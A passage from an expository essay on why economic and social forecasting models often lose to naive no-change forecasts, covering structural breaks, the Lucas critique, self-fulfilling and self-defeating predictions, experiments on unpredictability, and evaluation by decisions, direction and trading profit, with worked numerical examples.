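y(t+1) = 5 + 0.5 × [y(t) − 5] + e(t+1) = 2.5 + 0.5 × y(t) + e(t+1)

The model's forecasts are therefore 1.5 too low on average in every period, and its average squared error is 1.5² + 1 = 3.25. The no-change forecast also does badly while the series climbs, but its average squared error then returns to 1.33, its level before the break. The model was better before the break, with an average squared error of 1.00.

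Forecasters can add a model's recent errors to its next forecast, as with Christ's consumption equation. Econometricians call this intercept correction. The table shows average squared errors with and without it.

| Forecast | Before the break | 1st period after | 2nd | 3rd | Once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| No change | 1.33 | 3.58 | 1.90 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
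| Old model plus its last error | 2.00 | 4.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Old model plus the average of its last four errors | 1.25 | 3.50 | 2.52 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

The break adds 2.25 to every forecast's squared error in the first period, because nobody predicted it. After that, the forecasts differ in how fast they adapt. The model corrected with four errors beats the no-change forecast both before the break and once the series has settled. Hendry and Clements argue that simple methods win forecasting contests because they adapt, not because they are simple; a straight-line trend is also simple, but it forecasts badly.

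In general, once the series has settled around its new mean, the no-change forecast beats the old model at every horizon if the mean has moved by more than one standard deviation of the series. This is because the no-change forecast's average squared error exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the new mean by V × (1 − φ^h)², where V is the variance of the series and h the horizon, while the old model's exceeds it by (shift in the mean)² × (1 − φ^h)². In the example, the standard deviation is 1.15 and the mean moved by 3. With a shift that large, the model is less accurate than the no-change forecast over all periods combined if its mean is out of date in more than about 15 per cent of them.

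Other breaks do less harm. If φ rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and the mean stayed at 2, the old model's average squared error would rise only from 1.00 to 1.25. If φ instead fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the error would rise to 1.09.

Yoon (1998), in *Forecasting with structural change*, shows that a no-change forecast can have a lower average squared error than the true model when there is structural change. Hendry and Clements cite a test at Norway's central bank in which crude extrapolations were more accurate than the bank's model up to four quarters ahead but less accurate at twelve. However, they also cite a large comparison by Stock and Watson in which no-change forecasts did relatively poorly.

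Professional forecasters can also be slow to adapt. According to *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities* (Rossi, 2019), two-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts from both the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff were too low in the 1970s, then too high for two decades. A standard test did not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased (p-values of about 0.8) because the early and late errors cancelled, but a test on shorter windows of data did. Oil shocks explain some of the early errors, but the long run of overestimates is what one would expect if forecasters adjusted slowly to lower inflation.

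A model's advantage over the no-change forecast can also shrink while its equation remains true. Suppose the change in a series equals a predictor x plus noise, and both have a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows x has an RMSE 29 per cent lower than that of the no-change forecast. If the variance of x falls to 0.1, the RMSE is only 5 per cent lower.

### When people adapt to a policy

Some relationships change because people respond to a new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the coefficients in economic models reflect people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. When a government changes its policy, people revise their expectations and the coefficients change. This argument, now known as the Lucas critique, differs from the thermostat argument, in which policy hides a relationship that stays the same.

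One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15 per cent of its value each year. The credit is 10 per cent, and capital costs firms 14 per cent a year. A firm that buys now saves 10, which is worth 11.4 next year.

If the credit is permanent, new machines will still be 10 per cent cheaper next year, so the firm's used machine will be worth 8.5 less than its usual 85, and the firm's net gain will be 2.9. If the credit lasts only a year, the firm avoids that loss and gains the full 11.4.

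Firms also have a reason to wait when there is no credit. If they see a one-in-five chance that it will return next year, buying now carries an expected loss of 1.7. This raises the total incentive to buy while the credit is available to 11.4 + 1.7 = 13.1, or 4.5 times the incentive from a permanent credit. Lucas calculated the same ratio, though he thought the true one would be somewhat smaller because firms take time to adjust. Economists who assume that firms see every credit as permanent will badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

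The Lucas critique matters more for predicting the effects of policies than for forecasting the next quarter. Lucas considered it "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts and praised the forecasting record of large models. Hendry and Clements see no empirical support for the critique. They suggest that people may use simple adaptive forecasts, which keep working when policy changes. The critique could explain why a model fails after a major reform, but it probably does not explain why models so often lose to no-change forecasts in ordinary years.

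### When a forecast changes the outcome

People also react to forecasts. The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that comes true because people act on it. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) contrasts it with the self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that prevents what it predicts.

People's reactions to a forecast can make it come true or make it fail. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service forecasts a quiet road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate published forecasts of the economy impossible.

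*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers a simple formula for a self-defeating election forecast. Let p be a candidate's chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and q the published chance. The candidate's chance becomes

w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × p, where w = 4 × (q − 0.5)²

The more confident the forecast, the more of the leader's supporters stay at home and the closer the race becomes. If p is 90 per cent, publishing 90 per cent cuts the candidate's chance to 64 per cent. But publishing 78 per cent makes the chance 78 per cent, so that forecast is right.

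In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that if an outcome responds continuously to a forecast, some forecast will be correct even after people react to it. Suppose the forecast and the outcome must both lie between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if it responds without jumps, the two must be equal for at least one forecast in that range. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes an objection by Henshel and others that people's reactions are rarely continuous.

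Perdomo (2025) removes that condition in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, starting from algorithms that stay calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses. The paper turns them into a rule that picks its forecasts partly at random and is calibrated however people react.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose depositors react to a trusted forecaster so strongly that each bank's chance of failing always equals the probability the forecaster publishes for it. A forecast of 50 per cent for every bank is then perfectly calibrated but explains none of the variation in which banks fail. A forecast of zero for every bank is also calibrated, and it is always right. Perdomo proves that a calibrated forecast can be the worst available, because other forecasts would have produced more predictable outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner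 use "steering" for improving accuracy by changing outcomes, as opposed to "learning".

People's reactions can also make a published no-change forecast wrong. Suppose each extra minute of forecast delay on a road deters enough drivers to cut the actual delay by 1.2 minutes, and only a forecast of 25 minutes would come true. If the traffic service forecasts 10 minutes on the first day and then forecasts the previous day's actual delay each day, the actual delays on the first three days will be 43, 3 and 51 minutes.

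These reactions cannot explain most of the defeats in the forecasting record. Meese and Rogoff, for example, made their exchange-rate forecasts for the 1970s after the event, so no trader could have reacted to them. Reactions are a more plausible explanation for the failure of trading rules and of forecasts that people use, such as those of central banks. Rossi cites a study in which some trading rules stopped working soon after their publication. Traders may have followed the rules until the profits disappeared, or the rules may have worked only by luck.

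### When people copy one another

When people copy each other's choices, even someone who knows a product and its audience perfectly may be unable to predict whether it will succeed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a music website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

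The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each. Participants in a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the second each world ranked them by downloads, which made other people's choices easier to notice.

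Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. Some difference would arise by chance, so they compared it with the difference between random halves of the group that chose independently. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did, and unpredictability was greater in the second experiment. Downloads were also more unequal where people could see others' choices. Songs popular in the independent group rarely did badly and unpopular ones rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

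Music Lab does show a limit on prediction. Each world had the same songs and an equivalent audience, so knowing more about either could not have shown in advance in which world a song would succeed. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews also play a part. But the limit applies to forecasts made before anyone has chosen. Once a song is ahead, newcomers may keep it there by copying earlier visitors, which can make the latest figures a better guide to later ones.

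### A limit on prediction, or missing data?

Outside such an experiment, researchers see only one history, so they find it harder to tell whether a forecast failed because of chance or because of weak data and models. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate the two. They predicted how many times people would retweet a link, using only information available before the first tweet. With 852 million tweets from February 2015, they fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

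Information about a tweet's content explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in retweets. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained nearly 20 per cent. Adding the average number of retweets the user had received in the past raised the figure to 42 per cent, or 48 per cent for tweets with complete data. That average alone explained almost as much as all the information together. Predicting that users will get about as many retweets as they did before is similar to a no-change forecast.

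A score that stops rising may have reached a limit, but better data might raise it again. Martin and colleagues therefore simulated 8 billion cascades (chains of retweets) in an artificial network of 7 million users, where they knew exactly how contagious each link was. When all links were equally contagious, a forecaster with this knowledge could explain 93 per cent of the variance. When contagiousness typically varied by 15 per cent between links, the figure fell to 60 per cent, because the most contagious links produced large and erratic cascades. Errors in estimating contagiousness lowered it further.

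The remaining 40 per cent was pure chance, which no data could remove. But these ceilings apply only to the simulated network and its simple rule for how links spread. The real data are consistent with a limit not far above 48 per cent but do not establish one.

Cascades are easier to predict once they have begun. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) proposes predicting whether a cascade that has reached a given size will double, rather than its final size.

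*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families when their child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The teams received data on 4,242 families with children born in large American cities around 2000, with 12,942 variables for each family collected between the child's birth and age nine. They saw the age-15 outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the others.

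The best entries explained about 20 per cent of the variance in grades and material hardship, and about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. Their RMSE was 11 per cent and 3 per cent lower, respectively, than that from predicting the average. They were only slightly better than a regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself or something similar at age nine.

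That benchmark was not a no-change forecast, which would probably have done worse than predicting the average for everyone. As with a stationary series, the average is the better forecast when the correlation between earlier and later values is below 0.5. Here the correlation is unlikely to be above √0.2, or about 0.45, because the best entries could use the earlier measure of grades and still explained only 20 per cent of the variance. The Challenge shows that complex models gained little over a simple one, but it does not show that no-change forecasts are hard to beat.

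It is also weaker evidence of a limit on prediction than Music Lab. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and all of them were badly wrong about the same few families. The choice of method is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, but the data might, since every team had the same data. The organisers had left out genetic and geographic information for privacy, and they note that other outcomes, data or groups might be more predictable.

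*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* distinguishes irreducible error, which remains however many cases a model is trained on, from learning error, which comes from having too few cases. Adding families would reduce only learning error. Adding variables would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error, much as extra coefficients add estimation error. Irreducible error in this sense depends on which variables researchers have measured, so even a large amount of it would not prove that a life is unpredictable in principle.

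## Does losing to no change make a model worthless?

A model may lose to a no-change forecast because the outcome is largely unpredictable, because a relationship has changed, or because the model is wrong about causes. Only an error about causes would make it worthless to someone who wants to explain events or choose a policy.

### The case against the model

Moosa and Burns explain that economists call the exchange-rate record a puzzle because firms that want to maximise profit should not pay for forecasts when more accurate ones are free.

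Friedman objected on scientific grounds that Christ's model had captured none of the important causes, and many economists still apply his test. Engel and Wu call beating the no-change forecast on average squared error the "gold standard" for exchange-rate models.

A good fit to past data cannot replace such a test. Christ argues in *Assessing Applied Econometric Results* (1993) that the test should use data that did not exist when the economist built the model. Suppose a model describes the data for 1950–91 well. Christ would trust it more if an economist had built it in 1972, before the 1973 oil crisis, than if they had built it in 1992. Fitting the 1992 version only to data up to 1971 would hardly help, because its builder had already seen the later data when choosing the equations.

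### When a sound theory forecasts badly

Hendry and Clements argue that a model's forecast accuracy is poor evidence about whether it has the causes right. After a shift in the mean, a model with the right causes can forecast worse than a method that includes no causes, such as no change. Correcting the model's intercept can then restore its accuracy without changing the causal relationships in it.

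*Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2001) gives a British example. People hold less money when other assets pay more interest, so economists' equations used the interest rate on those assets as the cost of holding money. In 1984 a new law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, and holdings of money rose by more than 40 per cent in about two years. The equations failed badly, but a forecast that money would keep growing at its latest rate did not.

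The theory still held, however. If other assets pay 10 per cent and current accounts start to pay 6, the cost of holding money falls from 10 per cent to 4. The same equations stayed stable once economists measured the cost this way.

Economists made that repair after the model failed, and a defender can rescue almost any theory by finding a missing variable. The British repair is more convincing than most because the law gave an independent reason for it. Breaks also explain only some losses to no change. Hendry and Clements expect a well-specified causal model to beat no change in normal times, so a model that loses even then needs another defence, such as Engel and West's theorem or the thermostat argument.

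Christ came to doubt that any fixed true model of the economy exists. He regards each model as an approximation that gets worse with time, and requires only that it describe events for a few quarters or years after it is built. Some models last much longer. When Christ retested an old equation linking the speed at which money circulates to an interest rate, it did about as well as it had nearly forty years earlier.

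### What happens if policy changes?

Many structural models are built to make conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if, say, a government cuts taxes. If unemployment is 6 per cent, the no-change forecast is 6 per cent whether or not the government cuts taxes, because, as Friedman noted, a naive forecast like this one predicts that policies have no effect.

Hendry and Mizon show that a model's estimate of the effect is better than zero if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect. If the tax cut really lowers unemployment by 0.5 points, any estimate between 0 and 1 point is an improvement. They suggest combining the two kinds of forecast:

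f(t+1) = y(t) + [model's forecast with the policy − model's forecast without it]

If the model is wrong about the level of unemployment, the error appears in both of its forecasts and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the table, a structural break has left the model's forecasts far too low. It predicts 4.5 per cent unemployment without the tax cut and 4.1 per cent with it, but the actual figure is 5.5 per cent.

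| Forecast | Unemployment, per cent | Miss, points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Model, with the tax cut | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Average of the two | 5.05 | 0.45 |
| No change plus the model's estimated effect | 5.6 | 0.1 |

Hendry and Mizon prove that this kind of combination has no bias if the model described the economy correctly before the break and people's response to the policy has not changed. They admit that this is a very strong assumption.

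Central banks already mix the two approaches. According to Rossi, Federal Reserve staff typically assume in their main forecast that the dollar will stay constant, and may add scenarios in which it rises or falls.

A model can also be good at estimating effects and bad at forecasting totals. Suppose a tax model forecasts taxable spending of 500 billion and the government raises the rate from 20 to 21 per cent. If a recession cuts spending to 450 billion, the model's revenue forecast of 105 billion will be 10.5 billion too high, but its estimate of 5 billion in extra revenue from the rate rise will be only 0.5 billion too high.

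This defence shows only that a losing model may give good policy advice. Hendry and Clements warn that changes in the coefficients that matter most for policy can be hard to detect in forecast errors, so accurate forecasts don't guarantee good advice either. They conclude that "policy models need policy evaluation", which means checking estimated effects against what happened when policies changed. Agencies also find it hard to separate forecasts from policy advice. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) observe in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* that agencies publish forecasts together with narratives and often base policy on the combination. If a forecast was based on the narrative, its failure should at least cast doubt on that narrative.

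### Judging theories of violence by their forecasts

Conflict researchers often test a theory by adding its variables to a basic model and checking whether the forecasts improve. *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* (Mittermaier and Gottwick, 2026) shows that this test can be very misleading. The study forecasts communal violence in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders, for squares about 55 kilometres wide over three-month periods. It uses data for 2012–19 to build the models and data for 2020 to test them.

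One theory attributes violence to environmental problems such as drought and competition for land, and another to governance problems such as weak institutions and distrust of leaders. When the models left out past violence, adding either set of variables improved on a basic model with only population density and night-time lights, and the environmental variables helped more than the governance ones. Once the models included past violence, neither set made any real difference. The model has a random component, and two runs of the same model often differed more than models with different variables did.

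Mittermaier and Gottwick explain that past violence already reflects its causes. If the loss of farmland led to clashes last season, those clashes are in the data, and knowing about the loss adds little to the forecast. This helps explain why no-change forecasts are so hard to beat, since the latest value already reflects everything that has moved the series. A theory can therefore be correct without improving a forecast.

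They recommend a different method, which divides each prediction of the full model among its variables. By this measure governance mattered significantly more than the environment, the reverse of the ranking when past violence was left out, so which theory looks stronger depends on the method. The new method shows which variables the model relied on, not what causes violence, and Mittermaier and Gottwick warn that its results hold only within the model.

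They add that a model with other variables might detect warning signs in places with no past violence.

### The value of a warning

A no-change forecast can never warn of a recession or a new war, which may be all a user wants to know. Granger and Pesaran argue in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* that researchers should judge forecasts by the decisions they lead to. They illustrate this with a problem that has two possible states of the world and two possible actions.

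Suppose a relief agency can place supplies in a country for $1 million a month. If war breaks out and the supplies are not there, the agency loses $20 million. War breaks out 20 times in 1,000 country-months. A model raises 100 alarms, and 12 of them are correct.

| | No change | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks missed | 20 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 88 |
| RMSE, counting an outbreak or alarm as 1 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
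| Cost of supplies, million dollars | 0 | 100 |
| Losses from missed outbreaks, million dollars | 400 | 160 |
| Total cost, million dollars | 400 | 260 |

The model's RMSE is more than twice that of the no-change forecast, yet it saves the agency 140 million dollars. If a missed outbreak cost less than about 8.3 million dollars, the agency would do better to ignore the model.

Constant alarms would not help either, because supplying every country every month would cost 1 billion. Meteorologists use the Kuipers score to avoid rewarding such forecasts. It is the share of events that a forecaster caught minus the share of quiet periods with a false alarm. The model scores 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51, while a forecaster who always or never raises the alarm scores zero.

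A model can make up for a high RMSE by giving useful warnings, but many do not. Private economists, for instance, predicted hardly any of the recessions of the 1990s a year ahead.

### Direction and profit

Currency traders care about the direction of a move as well as its size. Moosa and Burns argue that the Meese-Rogoff puzzle exists only because economists judge forecasts by the size of their errors. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, had made a similar point to explain why firms buy forecasts no more accurate than a naive model's. They found only a very weak relationship between the usual error measures and profits.

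In the next example, a trader buys a currency when the forecast is for a rise and sells it when the forecast is for a fall. All figures are percentages, and profits ignore interest and trading costs.

| Month | Actual change | Forecast change | Error | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | +3 | +1 |
| 3 | +3 | +6 | −3 | +3 |
| 4 | −2 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | +1 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
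| 6 | −3 | −6 | +3 | +3 |

The forecast's RMSE is 3.0, compared with 2.2 for no change, but the trader earns 8 per cent. In a more extreme teaching example from the Economics Network, which supports economics lecturers in Britain, one forecast had an average squared error about 4,000 times that of another, yet only the one with the larger error predicted direction better than chance.

In *A reappraisal of the Meese–Rogoff puzzle* (2014), Moosa and Burns used the same currencies, periods and estimation methods as Meese and Rogoff. The models still lost to the no-change forecast on RMSE, but they beat it on direction, on profit, and on a measure that combines direction with the size of the errors. *The unbeatable random walk in exchange rate forecasting* (2014) reports that the standard monetary model beat the no-change forecast on direction and profit at every horizon. It also dismisses other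 researchers' wins on RMSE as false, because their models typically include the exchange rate's own past and so contain a random walk.

That last objection is weak, because a forecaster who starts from the latest value and improves on it has beaten the no-change forecast if the improvement is statistically significant.

Moosa and Burns are right that RMSE can hide a valuable forecast. Suppose that monthly changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, and that a model gets the direction right 55 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the move. The average move is 2.4 per cent, so a trader who follows the model gains (0.55 − 0.45) × 2.4 = 0.24 per cent a month, or nearly 3 per cent a year. The best forecast the model can give is a rise or fall of 0.24 per cent, and its RMSE is only 0.3 per cent below that of no change. A Diebold-Mariano test would need about 3,800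 monthly forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement in RMSE. A test that counts correct directions would need about 620.

But this also means that a model with real skill at predicting direction should beat no change on RMSE, if only narrowly, once its forecasts are scaled down. In the six-month example, halving every forecast cuts the RMSE to 1.2, well below that of no change. A model that still loses on RMSE after such an adjustment probably has little skill.

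Collecting even 620 monthly forecasts would take more than fifty years. Meese and Rogoff had about 55 for each currency, and with that many a model must get the direction right about 61 per cent of the time for the result to be significant. If Moosa and Burns, like Meese and Rogoff, gave the models the true future values of their inputs, no trader could have earned the profits Moosa and Burns report.

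The no-change forecast is also easy to beat on direction because it usually predicts none, so a coin toss is a fairer benchmark. Averages are again an exception. *Evaluating random walk forecasts of exchange rates* finds that random-walk forecasts of quarterly averages do predict direction, much as a month's last price does for monthly averages.

Predicting the right direction doesn't guarantee a profit either. Moosa (2015), in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, studied 45 currency pairs and found that getting the direction right was neither necessary nor sufficient for a profit, although profit depended more on direction than on the size of the errors. One reason is that interest also affects profit. If a trader borrows at 1 per cent to hold a currency that pays 5 per cent, and the currency falls by 2 per cent, the trader still gains about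 2 per cent. The size of the moves matters too. A trader who predicts the direction correctly in seven months out of ten, gaining 1 per cent each time, but loses 3 per cent in each of the other three ends up about 2 per cent down. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* therefore recommends weighting each correct or incorrect prediction by the size of the move.

A trader can even make money from a no-change forecast. If exchange rates stay the same, a trader can profit by borrowing in currencies with low interest rates and lending in those with high ones, a strategy called the carry trade. Jordà and Taylor (2009) studied this strategy, whose simple version is prone to occasional large losses. Profits over a few years may therefore reflect a risk of losses that have not happened yet, whether the trader relied on a model or a no-change forecast.
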